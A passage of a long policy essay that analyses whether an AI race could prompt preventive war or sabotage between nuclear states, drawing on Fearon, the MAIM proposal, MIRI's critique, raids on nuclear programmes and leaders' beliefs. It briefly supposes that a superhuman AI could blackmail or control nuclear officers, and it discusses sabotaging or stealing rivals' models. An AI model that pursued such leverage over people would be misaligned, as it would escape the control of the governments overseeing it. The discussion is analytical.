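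A weaker state could also make the attacker's task harder, even without AGI of its own. Fearon describes many possible countermeasures:

- It could use decoys and move its launchers at random, so that even a very intelligent opponent could not predict where they would be.
- It could keep submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Baikal in Russia or Lake Qinghai in China, out of reach of an enemy's anti-submarine forces.
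- It could disconnect its nuclear control systems from outside networks and protect its orders with random codes printed on paper.
- It could get around missile defences with missiles that change course in flight, underwater drones or small bombs smuggled into the enemy's country.

Russia has already developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo that missile defences can't stop, apparently in part because it worried about American defences. Fearon also cites the researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining data from all the sensors needed for a first strike may be too hard for any computer. A cyberattack could avoid some of these difficulties by disabling the systems that control nuclear weapons. But the effect would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the systems recovered.

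The countermeasures are the most convincing part of Fearon's case against a lasting nuclear advantage, but they take time. If the leading state could develop a threatening new capability in six months and its rival needed three years to respond, the rival could be exposed for two and a half years. Fearon acknowledges that the speed of the response would depend on politics and organisation. Some countermeasures would also be dangerous. Missiles that need no contact after launch are harder to hack but impossible to recall, and hiding bombs in another country as a deterrent could start a war.

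AI could also change a crisis without making a first strike reliable. Fearon compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side shows how much risk it will accept. The state that cares more about the stakes can often outbid the stronger one. But a leading state that expected to suffer much less damage might accept more risk than before. Fearon thinks a deliberate first strike would remain unlikely, and worries more about a tense crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first.

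Under his argument, a leading state could still gain a lot. It could use better weapons against countries without nuclear forces, or take territory that a nuclear power didn't consider vital. One of his examples is a Chinese attack on American forces in the western Pacific at the start of a war over Taiwan. Such a lead could be valuable, and rivals could have reason to fear it, even if it never allowed one nuclear power to conquer another.

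If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed state that trails in AI would have a much weaker case for preventive war, provided that it kept its nuclear forces well protected. China or Russia would be more like the United States in the 1950s, which expected to lose only its superiority, than like Japan in 1941, which feared becoming helpless. A country without nuclear weapons or a reliable ally would have more reason to share Japan's fear, but less ability to attack.

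### Can anyone say what superhuman AI could not do?

One could reply that Fearon is judging superhuman AI by human standards. An AI far more intelligent than people might find ways around nuclear deterrence that nobody today can imagine. A chess player can't list the moves a much stronger opponent will make, and for the same reason a list of countermeasures can't prove that deterrence would survive.

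Fearon answers that this reply proves too much. If we may imagine AI doing anything that the laws of physics allow, there would be endless threats and no defence against them. The only rational policy would be to destroy all advanced AI work immediately, everywhere, by force if necessary. Even winning the race would make no sense for a country, because no system of oversight would be strong enough for it to trust its own leaders with such power.

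He also thinks we can identify some limits without knowing how superhuman AI would work. It could not travel faster than light. If a general privately flipped coins to choose among several plans, the AI could not know the choice before the order went out. It also could not predict precisely how a war would develop, because small events that no one can observe may change the outcome. These limits matter more than intelligence for a first strike, because the attacker lacks information that it can't get by thinking harder.

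This answer works better as a guide to policy than as proof. A government can't plan around every imaginable danger, and it would be reckless to start a war over a capability that nobody can describe. But the limits Fearon identifies don't cover every route around deterrence. He admits that he does not know what a country could do if AI were able to control or blackmail the people in charge of its nuclear weapons. He considers it fanciful that AI could make huge majorities of people believe anything. Blackmailing a few officers is much less fanciful, though the attacker would have to reach enough of them to stop every weapon from being used, and couldn't safely find out beforehand whether it had.

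## Would a strike on a rival's AI programme stop it?

A government that expects a rival's AI to leave it helpless still has no reason to attack unless an attack would end the rival's programme or slow it enough to change the outcome. Slowing a programme is much easier than ending it, but also less valuable. In the worked example based on Fearon's model, a state would accept far smaller losses for a short delay than for a war that settled the contest.

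How much a delay helps the attacker depends on how it can use the time. Suppose the leading state is 12 months ahead and an attack sets its AI programme back by nine months. The lead shrinks to three months if the attacker's own programme keeps going, but returns to 12 if the leading state retaliates and sets that programme back by nine months too.

A state without a strong AI programme would gain only time from a strike. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack American AI, because it can't otherwise compete. But Russia couldn't use the delay to catch up, so it might have to attack repeatedly. If each attack had an 80 percent chance of causing a one-year delay, the chance of five successes in a row would be about one in three.

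### The case for mutual sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known argument that force could restrain an AI race. It predicts that if any state makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals will sabotage its projects, a situation it calls mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Rivals would see such a bid as a threat to their survival, because a state that built superintelligence could dominate everyone else if it kept control and could get everyone killed if it lost control.

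The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. MAIM would work at an earlier stage, with states threatening to disable a dangerous project before anyone finished it. A government that expected to lose its project would have little reason to race. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) uses this difference as its main answer to critics who judge MAIM by nuclear standards. MAIM does not require forces that can survive a first strike, and the risk of sabotage might deter a state even if it could never tell who was responsible.

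Hendrycks and Khoja think AI development is vulnerable to attack. Training the best models takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that companies can't easily put them underground. Most AI companies have weak security, and the supply of the best chips is fragile. A country could fix some of these weaknesses, but that would take time and money, while its rivals could spend theirs on better AI. If the leading state spent a year moving its computers to protected sites, for example, its rivals might gain as much as they would from a successful attack.

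MAIM is partly a forecast and partly a recommendation. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect states to threaten sabotage whatever anyone advises, and they want governments to make those threats more predictable. States would discuss which projects they would not tolerate, begin with limited measures and escalate only if a rival pressed on. They would avoid protecting their own facilities so heavily that others thought they were preparing a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja hope this would hold for some years, until states could move to an arrangement with reliable verification.

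### What would trigger an attack?

*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tests MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence. Its main criticism is that MAIM has no clear line that states could monitor and enforce. MIRI does not object to force in principle. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *TIME* in 2023 that countries in a global moratorium on advanced AI should be willing to bomb a data centre that violated it.

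Hendrycks has proposed that states act once a rival has a large number of AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement. MIRI considers this about as late as a state could act. The change would also be hard to see from abroad, because the same systems could be doing ordinary software work the day before. Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI finds this circular, since a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it needs the inspections to detect.

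Hendrycks and Khoja answer that under most projections a state would have months or years between fully automated research and superintelligence. Like Delaney, they think vague limits can still deter. The United States has never said exactly how severe a cyberattack on its infrastructure would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down its power grid.

The power grid is an imperfect comparison because everyone would know if the grid had gone down, whereas governments could argue for months about whether a company's AI research was fully automated. Anthropic's own index shows how unclear the transition to full automation can be, because the share of research that Claude led rose steeply in 2026 while people still supervised the work.

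A threat to attack late could even speed up a race. Mazarr, a RAND researcher, worries in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that a state which reached superintelligence before its rivals struck could then prevent the strike. That would give states a reason to hurry through the period in which they were vulnerable. He also expects superintelligence to arrive at different times in different fields, which would make it harder still to say when an attack was justified.

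MIRI prefers an earlier line, such as a limit on making advanced chips or on gathering large numbers of them in one place. Inspectors could check such limits much more easily, and an attacker would not have to act at the last minute. But states would have to give up some benefits of advanced AI and threaten force over a danger still years away.

### How much would survive?

Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Mueller, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks the size and diversity of the American AI industry already make it hard to attack effectively, and that crippling it would take far more than a few small strikes with low casualties.

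Damage would also be temporary. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a country could rebuild its data centres or move training to other sites. Companies may also learn to train a model across many scattered facilities. MIRI notes that developers regularly save their progress, so an interrupted training run could resume from the last good copy.

MIRI cites Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium enrichment machines, as a precedent. It probably affected only about 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. AI hardware is more varied and belongs to many organisations, so MIRI expects sabotage to slow development rather than stop it. Similarly, in two tabletop exercises that simulated a race between the United States and China, participants often sabotaged each other's projects, and both sides kept advancing, but more slowly.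 The exercises are weak evidence, because their results depend on what the designers and players already believed about sabotage.

A rough calculation shows how much damage an attack might need to do to cause a useful delay. Suppose a country's AI computing power doubles every year, and the country rebuilds at the same rate after an attack. If the attack destroys a share s of that computing power, the country needs log₂(1/(1 − s)) years to return to its earlier level.

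| Share of computing power destroyed | Time to recover |
|---|---|
| 11% | 2 months |
| 50% | 1 year |
| 75% | 2 years |
| 90% | 3 years and 4 months |

If the country had 300 data centres of equal size, an attacker would have to destroy 150 to delay it by a year. Even that might not slow the most important project. If the project used a fifth of the country's computing power before the attack, the government could maintain its supply by giving it two-fifths of what was left. But the table could also understate the delay. If the attack or a trade cut-off made new chips so scarce that computing power doubled every two years instead of every year, every recovery time would be twice as long.

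These figures may also explain why the two sides disagree about how vulnerable AI is. Hendrycks and Khoja are thinking of a project that needs an enormous number of chips in one place, while Mazarr and Mueller are thinking of a whole national industry. Stopping one training run is much easier than keeping a rival from ever repeating it.

A strike would also achieve less once training is complete, because a finished model is a set of files that a company can copy and store in many places. Damage to the computers before then delays the model, but later damage only limits how many copies can run and how fast. The researchers would still know how they built the model and could probably do it again with less trial and error. An attacker that waited until a rival's AI was clearly dangerous might therefore struggle to destroy its most valuable part.

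The same fact gives a trailing state an alternative to attacking. In a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's essay, someone writing as a co-author of the MAIM paper suggests that stealing a model could count as a form of MAIM, since it narrows the gap between the two states. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very probably steal an American model if it wanted to, given current security. China might still have too few chips to use the model as widely as its American owner. Even so, Mueller notes that a government planning to copy American AI could see a preventive attack as counterproductive, because it would disrupt the work it hoped to copy.

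### Does sabotage have to succeed to be useful?

Iskander Rehman, writing with Mueller and Mazarr, argues that even fairly effective sabotage might not deter a state from pursuing superintelligence. A state whose project is sabotaged loses the project, but it would also lose it by giving it up. If that is the worst that can happen, the state might as well try. For example, if a project costs 1 and success would be worth 20, the state should go ahead unless its rivals have more than a 95 percent chance of stopping it.

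To deter such a state, its rivals would have to threaten something worse than the loss of the project, so showing that data centres were vulnerable would no longer be enough. MIRI warns that this would turn MAIM from a threat to make a project fail into a threat of wider punishment, which is more likely to escalate.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if a state insists on racing. The state would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. If its rivals tied their threats to the most dangerous methods, it might choose safer ones. And if it ignored every warning and fortified its facilities, its rivals would learn that its intentions were hostile.

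That last inference is doubtful. A state might protect its data centres because it wanted dominance, or because other states had threatened to attack them. The two motives would be especially hard to tell apart if MAIM were official policy. The claim that sabotage could slow a race is stronger, since it doesn't require anyone to read the other side's motives. Delaney puts the chance that MAIM will slow AI development at about 25 percent, counting a delay of only six months as enough.

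### Exposed or protected?

If vulnerable facilities invite attack, the obvious remedy is to protect them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), inspired by the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and to back the promise by dispersing and defending their own. He argues that the Cold War rivals avoided war because neither could get away with a first strike, so a system built on the constant threat of one is the opposite of what kept the peace.

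However, protection is expensive, and most of the cost comes before anyone knows whether it was needed. Mueller warns that an attacker can target whichever weak points remain. A low chance of success also does little to discourage an attack that costs almost nothing to try, so protection works best when it makes attacks expensive as well as unlikely to succeed.

Hendrycks and his co-authors instead want both sides to keep their AI projects exposed. The commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay suggests that states might agree to keep their computing power concentrated for this purpose, even if technical progress made that unnecessary. Mueller in effect replies that the United States would find this difficult because its AI industry is large, heavily duplicated and mostly privately owned.

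Whether to protect data centres from sabotage depends partly on what a frightened government would do if sabotage were no longer possible. It might decide that it had no good opportunity to attack and turn to its own defences. But Hendrycks and Khoja think a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer open war if it lost hope of disrupting or copying its rivals' work. Protecting data centres would then prevent small attacks but risk a much larger one. To start such a war, the government would have to believe it could succeed where sabotage had failed, which is hard to reconcile with Mazarr's view that only nuclear weapons could destroy enough targets.

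### What happened after strikes on nuclear programmes

Attacks on nuclear programmes are the nearest precedent, and Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Iraq never replaced the reactor, but it began a large secret effort to enrich uranium, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War.

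Israel's raid destroyed the Osirak reactor, but analysts disagree about how long it delayed an Iraqi bomb because they disagree about what Iraq would have done without the raid. Defenders of the raid point out that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. The political scientist Dan Reiter doubts that Iraq could have produced plutonium for weapons at Osirak while French technicians and international inspectors were watching. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a historian of the Iraqi programme, argues that the raid made Iraq, until then hesitant, determined to build a bomb.

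Syria responded differently. On 6 September 2007 Israel destroyed a building in the Syrian desert that American officials later described as a nearly finished reactor, built with North Korean help. Syria denied this, cleared the site and did not retaliate. It is not known to have built another reactor, so this raid comes closest to lasting prevention. But American intelligence had found no plant for extracting plutonium and had little confidence that the reactor was part of an active weapons programme. The civil war that began in 2011 also makes it impossible to say how long the raid alone would have stopped Syria.

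Iran had a much larger programme and more experience. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear and military sites in June 2025, and on 22 June the United States struck the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the sites. A leaked early assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that they had delayed the programme by a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months.

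Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, then suspended cooperation with inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency could no longer confirm the whereabouts of roughly 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade. The strikes had damaged Iran's nuclear programme but made what was left harder to monitor. In an AI race, a similar loss of oversight after a strike would bring back the uncertainty that can lead a government to attack on suspicion alone.

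The three cases suggest that the target's ability and desire to start again matter at least as much as the initial damage. Syria depended on foreign help and lost a single crucial building. Iraq and Iran kept many of their experts, and Iraq found another route. By this measure the United States and China would be the hardest targets, because each has many skilled researchers and several companies working on similar problems.

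These raids are also an unrepresentative sample. In 2010 Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied attacks on nuclear programmes that governments had carried out or seriously considered between 1941 and 2000. They found that states were more likely to attack or consider attacking when they had fought the target before, when the two states' foreign policy interests diverged and when the target was highly autocratic. A list of completed raids leaves out governments that considered attacking and decided against it, as the United States did with China in 1964. Some of them probably held back because they expected to fail, so completed raids may make force look more effective than it would be against a typical target.

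AI programmes differ from nuclear programmes in ways that would make them harder to stop with a strike. Israel could set back Iraq's plutonium route to a bomb by destroying one reactor that produced nothing for the Iraqi economy. An attack on American or Chinese AI would have to reach commercial facilities that belong to many firms and also serve ordinary customers. Nuclear programmes also need rare materials that inspectors can count, while a company can copy a trained model in full and move it to any site with suitable computers.

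A short delay would be more valuable to a state that is behind in AI than it was to Israel in 1981. Israel already had nuclear weapons when it bombed Iraq's reactor, so it didn't need the extra time to catch up. A state six months behind in AI could use a six-month delay to draw level, unless retaliation set its own programme back as much.

None of the three countries had nuclear weapons when they were attacked, but both leading AI powers do. The closest parallel in that respect is 1969, when the Soviet Union held back from attacking China even though China had only a small nuclear arsenal.

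## What leaders believe and how sure they are

Leaders cannot know before a strike how long it would delay a rival's AI or how the rival would respond. They have to rely on their beliefs about whether a harmful shift in power is coming, whether force would stop it, and whether they could keep the fighting from escalating. They can be confident about one of these and doubt the others. American officials in the late 1940s knew the Soviet Union would get the bomb but doubted that bombing would defeat the country. Japan's leaders in 1941 were surer of their country's decline than of victory.

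Doubts about these beliefs compound. Suppose a rival's AI programme would do a government 5 units of harm if it succeeded. Sabotaging the programme would do the government 0.5 units of harm, plus another 10 if it led to a major war. Leaders who were certain that the programme was dangerous and that sabotage would end it should accept up to a 45 percent chance of war. If they were 70 percent sure of each, the limit would be about 20 percent, and at 50 percent it would be 7.5 percent. If they were only 30 percent sure of each, sabotage would not be worthwhile even with no risk of war.

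Moderate overconfidence can therefore lead leaders to accept a much higher risk of war. Leaders who ought to be 50 percent sure that the programme is dangerous and that sabotage would work, but are 70 percent sure of both, would accept more than two and a half times as much risk as they would at 50 percent.

### Why beliefs may matter more than the technology

In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller points out that an AI race can cause a war only if it makes leaders more interested in using force, whether from fear, hatred or a sense of invincibility, and they then decide that an attack is worth the risks. Both steps happen in leaders' minds, so he thinks their expectations of AGI matter more than the actual speed of progress towards it.

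What they expect AGI to do matters as much as when they expect it. Mueller lists four powers that its advocates have claimed for it:

- weapons and cyberattacks that other states can't defend against;
- defences that would protect a country even from a large nuclear strike;
- explosive economic growth;
- tools for manipulating a rival's political system.

A leader who expected a rival's AI lead to bring only economic growth might fear a gradual loss of influence. One who expected it to bring defences against nuclear weapons would fear losing the protection of a nuclear arsenal. Fearon thinks such defences are very unlikely, but his argument would not restrain a leader who had never heard it or did not accept it.

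Beliefs can also make an attack less likely. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might doubt that the American government could control and use an AGI built by a private company. If so, they could expect the United States to reach AGI first without expecting it to dominate China.

RAND has some evidence that people with different beliefs draw different conclusions from the same facts. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise in which participants advised the American president. They received intelligence reports that China had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months, and then learned that a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and wanted government support.

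Participants who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about the technology's dangers to humanity were willing to give up some of America's advantage in return for an understanding with China. The exercise only partly supports Mueller's argument, because an "aggressive" response could mean speeding up American AI, which is far less extreme than bombing a data centre, and the participants didn't have to live with the consequences of their choices.

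### Two presidents and China's bomb

In a 2017 article, the political scientist Rachel Whitlark used archival records to study how leaders' beliefs affected their decisions about preventive force. She compared Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, who faced the same Chinese nuclear programme in quick succession. Many other influences were the same for both men, so a difference in their responses is more likely to come from their beliefs.

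Volpe (2018), in *Article Review 91*, explains that Whitlark separates considering force from using it. Whitlark counts a leader as having considered force only if he had part of the national security apparatus work on the question and asked for studies of whether an attack was feasible. Her theory is mainly about whether leaders consider force. She argues that they rule it out only if they believe both that the spread of nuclear weapons is not especially dangerous and that they could deter this particular adversary once it had them.

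Kennedy held neither belief. He had long worried about nuclear accidents and about one country's bomb leading others to build their own, and he did not think the United States could deter a nuclear-armed Mao Zedong. He explored a range of military options. Johnson had more faith in deterrence, and Whitlark finds that he did not feel threatened enough to accept the consequences of an attack.

Volpe admires Whitlark's study but identifies several weaknesses. Kennedy had already ordered the relevant reports before his assassination, so Johnson had no need to ask for them. Johnson may have read them and concluded it was too late to stop China. After the Chinese test, he also appointed a committee whose options included destroying China's nuclear capability by force. Whitlark does not count this as considering an attack because the committee's members came from outside the government.

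George H. W. Bush is another awkward case for the theory. Whitlark classifies him as not having considered force against North Korea's nuclear programme, yet senior officials such as Dick Cheney and Paul Wolfowitz were strongly pessimistic about the spread of nuclear weapons. His administration avoided discussing an attack because doing so might have spoiled its diplomacy. The advisers' pessimism does not refute the theory, which is about the president's own beliefs, but the case shows that leaders can also rule out force for tactical reasons.

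Volpe's broadest objection is that few American officials have been optimistic about the spread of nuclear weapons. If optimism is rare, it can't be the main reason preventive war is rare. Whitlark's evidence is therefore more useful for explaining why two presidents approached one danger differently than for explaining the general record of restraint.

Whitlark (2021) develops the argument in her book *All Options on the Table* and maintains that a leader's outlook matters more than the structure of government institutions. According to Georgia Tech, she finds that the argument also applies well to Israel, where prime ministers have wide freedom to decide whether to use preventive force.

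For AI, the corresponding questions are whether a leader thinks a rival's AGI would be dangerous, and whether they think nuclear weapons would still deter that rival. Presidents in the 1960s had lived with nuclear weapons for years before taking office. Few of today's leaders can have held settled views on AGI for that long, so their advisers and their existing opinion of the rival may influence them more.

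### Telling belief from rhetoric

Leaders' public statements are weak evidence of what they believe, especially when made after an attack. The Cipher Brief's *From Bombing Iran to Negotiating Trump Explains His Red Line* quotes President Trump as saying that Iran would have used a nuclear bomb "within the first week" of having one. If he believed this before the June 2025 strikes, he fits Whitlark's theory well, because he thought deterrence would fail. But he was also defending his record, and the article warns that not everything he said in the interview was accurate.

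*Why the United States Acted Now Against Iran*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, says that stalled talks before the strikes probably strengthened fears within the American government that its chance to stop an Iranian bomb was disappearing. It also judges that Iran's supreme leader had probably not yet decided to build one. The perceived window therefore depended on what Iran might soon be able to do, as well as on what it had chosen to do.

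Claims about whether force works need the same care. A leader in another country who believed Trump's disputed claim that the strikes had obliterated Iran's nuclear sites would be too confident that attacking a rival's AI would work.

The best evidence of what leaders believe comes from private records made before a decision, such as those Whitlark used, but historians usually have to wait decades for them. Spending is easier to see but hard to interpret. A government that invests heavily in AI clearly thinks it is important, but it may want economic growth without expecting a decisive military lead. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* treats it as an open question whether China is racing to build the most advanced AI or expects to copy it later.

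Interviews can help when the interviewees have no recent decision to defend. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), draws on conversations with senior national security figures, including Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy. None of them was confident that they could predict how AI would affect international security or that they knew the best course of action. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, described the problem as "massive uncertainty", with decision-makers hearing both that AI will end the human race and that it can't add four-digit numbers.

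Another interviewee thought officials had enough information about AI but did not feel its importance, and called this a "visceral belief gap". If that is right, one dramatic event could change officials' minds much faster than evidence that builds up gradually. A cyberattack that no human team could have carried out might convince a government of AI's importance within days, although it would be weak evidence about whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence.

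AI companies also help form these beliefs. Pruet and colleagues ask readers to imagine that AI makes research on undersea sensors ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress, and submarines carrying nuclear weapons might no longer be able to hide. They offer this as an illustration, not a forecast, but a foreign government could read it as a hint of what OpenAI expects. Mueller advises a leading state not to exaggerate what AGI could do militarily. He admits that the American government has less influence over these expectations than companies do, and companies attract investment by raising them.

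### What can a leader conclude when experts disagree?

In 2025, forecasts in the collection by Kreps and colleagues differed widely on when advanced AI would arrive. Brundage expected AI to be capable of most economically valuable computer work by 2027. Vaynman and Volpe thought AGI could arrive in the early to middle 2030s. Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s, and thought that major economies, armed forces and governments would then need more than a few years to adopt it widely.

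Some of this disagreement is about definitions. Mueller counts a system as AGI only if it can improve itself, so Brundage's forecast could come true without AGI arriving in Mueller's sense. But a leader could not tell from a date alone whether to fear a power shift. Vaynman and Volpe expect the major powers to reach important milestones at nearly the same time, and they think doubts about the size or durability of a lead would discourage dramatic action.

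Kritik Bakis clarifies the disagreement with three questions: whether AI progress will speed up towards superintelligence or level off, whether breakthroughs will be easy or hard to copy, and whether China is racing for the most advanced AI. The answers give eight possible futures. China would have most to fear from an American lead in the two where progress speeds up and breakthroughs are hard to copy. The United States would have most to fear from China in only one of those two, where China is also racing.

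The eight futures are not equally likely, but a leader who thought faster progress and hard-to-copy breakthroughs each had an independent 50 percent chance would put the chance of both, the dangerous combination, at 25 percent. In the earlier example, even sabotage that was certain to work would then be worthwhile only if the chance of a major war was below 7.5 percent. The experts' views would not support a confident attack.

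However, leaders can ignore most of the experts. When opinion is divided, a leader who already wants to act can find respectable people who agree. American intelligence agencies disagreed about Iraq's nuclear programme in 2002, and the invasion still went ahead.

RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) recommends plans that the government can adapt as events unfold, and humility about competing strategies. Assuming the worst is a sensible way to decide which precautions to prepare, since a government can cancel them if they prove unnecessary, but a poor way to decide on an attack, since it can't undo a war.

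### Acting without confidence

Leaders who think conflict is coming anyway may attack even if they doubt they will win. Suppose a country would suffer losses of 4 in a war now and 6 in a war five years from now. Its leaders should wait unless they put the chance of the later war above two-thirds. If they expected a rival's AI to raise the later losses to 12, any chance above one-third would be enough to favor attacking now. Leaders who expect a larger shift can therefore be less certain that war is coming and still see attacking as better than waiting.

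The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes a similar logic behind the race itself. In its scenario, the United States and China both know that an AI system could destroy them, but each builds it anyway because it is more afraid of the other getting it first. This depends on each side expecting the other to continue, since a country that stops gains little safety if its rival takes the risk regardless. Both could avoid the danger if they both stopped, so the belief that nothing can stop the race helps to keep it going.

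A policy meant to slow a rival's AI could appear to confirm that the two countries are heading for war. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session of Intelligence Rising, a simulation game, with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within about an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator ruled that this raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The ruling shows how such a policy could have this effect, though it partly reflects the moderator's own assumptions.

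Closer monitoring might not calm rival states. Mazarr warns that if states threatened to sabotage any dangerous AI project, each would study the other's work with near-paranoid attention and could easily misread it. He would prefer that they see superintelligence as arriving in many small steps. Leaders who expected no single moment of danger would feel less pressure to act before it was too late.

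Mueller questions whether the hostility between China and the United States is permanent. He finds it remarkable that people who predict breathtaking technological change often assume that relations between the two countries will stay as they are. Both will probably have new leaders before AGI arrives. He recommends that they hold talks on reducing AI risks and on uses of AI that would benefit both, which he thinks could make peace at least slightly more attractive. He doesn't expect quick results, because governments give more weight to a rival's actions than to its words, and racing hard for AGI would undercut any reassurance.

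### Personal rule and overconfidence

Leaders, officials and experts are often more confident than they are accurate. McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, attributes this overconfidence partly to a lack of feedback. Weather forecasters become good at predicting rain because they make frequent predictions and soon find out whether they were right. A leader considering an attack on a rival's AI would have almost no similar cases to learn from.

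McDermott thinks the danger is greater in countries where one ruler holds most of the power. Such rulers face fewer institutional limits and tend to choose advisers for loyalty. Some of these advisers may not understand a new technology, and those who do may be afraid to contradict the ruler. Rulers who have fought their way to power also have reason to trust their instincts.

She expects new technology to make all this worse, because people can imagine the benefits of an untested system more easily than they can foresee how it will fail. Her example is the V-22 Osprey, a military aircraft whose supporters were overconfident about its performance and whose crashes killed more than 60 people.

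McDermott's argument is plausible, but her evidence is indirect because she applies general findings from psychology and doesn't test whether personal rulers make worse decisions about AI. Her argument is also in tension with Whitlark's. If the beliefs of elected presidents and prime ministers largely determine whether they consider preventive force, democratic institutions may restrain leaders less in these decisions than McDermott suggests.

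Overconfidence would not always lead to an attack either, because a ruler who was too sure of his own country's AI programme might see no need to stop anyone else's. The danger arises when a ruler is pessimistic about the AI race but has too much faith in his armed forces or intelligence services. Loyal advisers could encourage both attitudes if he rewarded them for warning of foreign threats and for promising that his plans would succeed.

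### Would AI give better advice?

AI could correct some of these mistakes. McDermott notes that overconfident people tend to neglect base rates, or how often something has happened in similar cases. An AI adviser could remind a leader how often past raids caused only a short delay, and it would have no career to protect. According to Pruet and colleagues, AI can now forecast world events about as accurately as experts, although an AI company has an interest in making that claim.

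States are becoming more likely to use AI in these decisions. *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) cites reports that companies and American special forces have tested AI systems designed to predict an adversary's attacks. In November 2024 Anthropic and the data company Palantir agreed to supply Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies, and Palantir promised it would help officials make decisions.

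Erskine and Miller worry most about automation bias, the tendency to trust and follow what a computer produces. They argue that fluent language makes this worse, because users assume the system has reasoned about the question and cares whether the answer is true. They deny that current language models can reason or care about truth. Even if they underestimate the models, the problem remains, because people have more reason to stop checking a system that is usually right.

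Wargames give some evidence of how AI advice differs from human judgement. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared the choices of language models with those of human players. The two groups broadly agreed on strategy but differed significantly in particular actions and in how much violence they treated as appropriate. When the models simulated a discussion among players, the simulated players agreed with one another so much that the researchers called it farcical. Telling a model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

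Those models are now old, and newer ones may do better. But the results suggest that a leader who asks an AI to imagine a debate among advisers might get the same easy agreement that a circle of loyalists would provide. The AI might also fail to show how a reckless opponent would differ from a cautious one, which is what the leader most needs to know about escalation.

War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* adds that AI tools in wargames give wrong answers with high confidence and that their answers change with the wording of the question. It rightly insists on comparing the tools with human players, who also have faults. But an official who wanted a particular answer could rephrase the question until the AI gave it, and the answer would look to the leader like independent support for the official's view. Asking several models the same question in opposing ways, and showing the leader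 all the answers, would make this harder.

AI advice could also improve some of a leader's beliefs much more than others. Planning a strike involves data on targets, defences and weapons, which AI can analyse quickly. But Mueller expects predicting whether a government will go to war to be among the hardest problems even for AGI, because many things influence the decision and there are few historical cases. A leader could have a precise estimate of how many data centres a strike would destroy, but little more than a guess about whether the rival would retaliate with nuclear weapons.

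## What an attack would be expected to cost

A guess about nuclear retaliation can matter more than a precise estimate of the damage to the target, because even a small chance of a terrible response adds a lot to an attack's expected cost. That cost is the direct cost of the attack plus, for each way the conflict might escalate, the chance of that escalation multiplied by the damage it would do:

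expected cost = c + p₁D₁ + p₂D₂ + p₃D₃

Here c is the direct cost, including any immediate political damage. The other terms stand for a limited exchange of attacks, an open war and a nuclear war. Suppose these would cause the attacker 5, 50 and 1,000 units of harm, respectively. The table applies the formula to three levels of action, using invented probabilities.

| Level of action | Direct cost | Chance of a limited exchange | Chance of open war | Chance of nuclear war | Expected cost |
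|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert interference | 0.1 | 10% | 1% | 0.05% | 1.6 |
| Limited overt force | 1 | 60% | 10% | 1% | 19 |
| Open war | 50 | – | Certain (already in the direct cost) | 10% | 150 |

The expected cost of covert interference is 16 times its direct cost, and almost a third of that expected cost comes from a one-in-2,000 chance of nuclear war. If that chance were one in 500, the expected cost would nearly double. No intelligence service could reliably tell those two probabilities apart, so leaders could badly underestimate the cost of covert interference.

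### Covert interference

Covert interference is secret action to slow or damage a rival's AI programme. In his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller notes that targets could include power supplies, AI models, researchers and investors as well as data centres. He thinks the choice of response depends largely on how extreme the act is and how easily the victim can identify the attacker.

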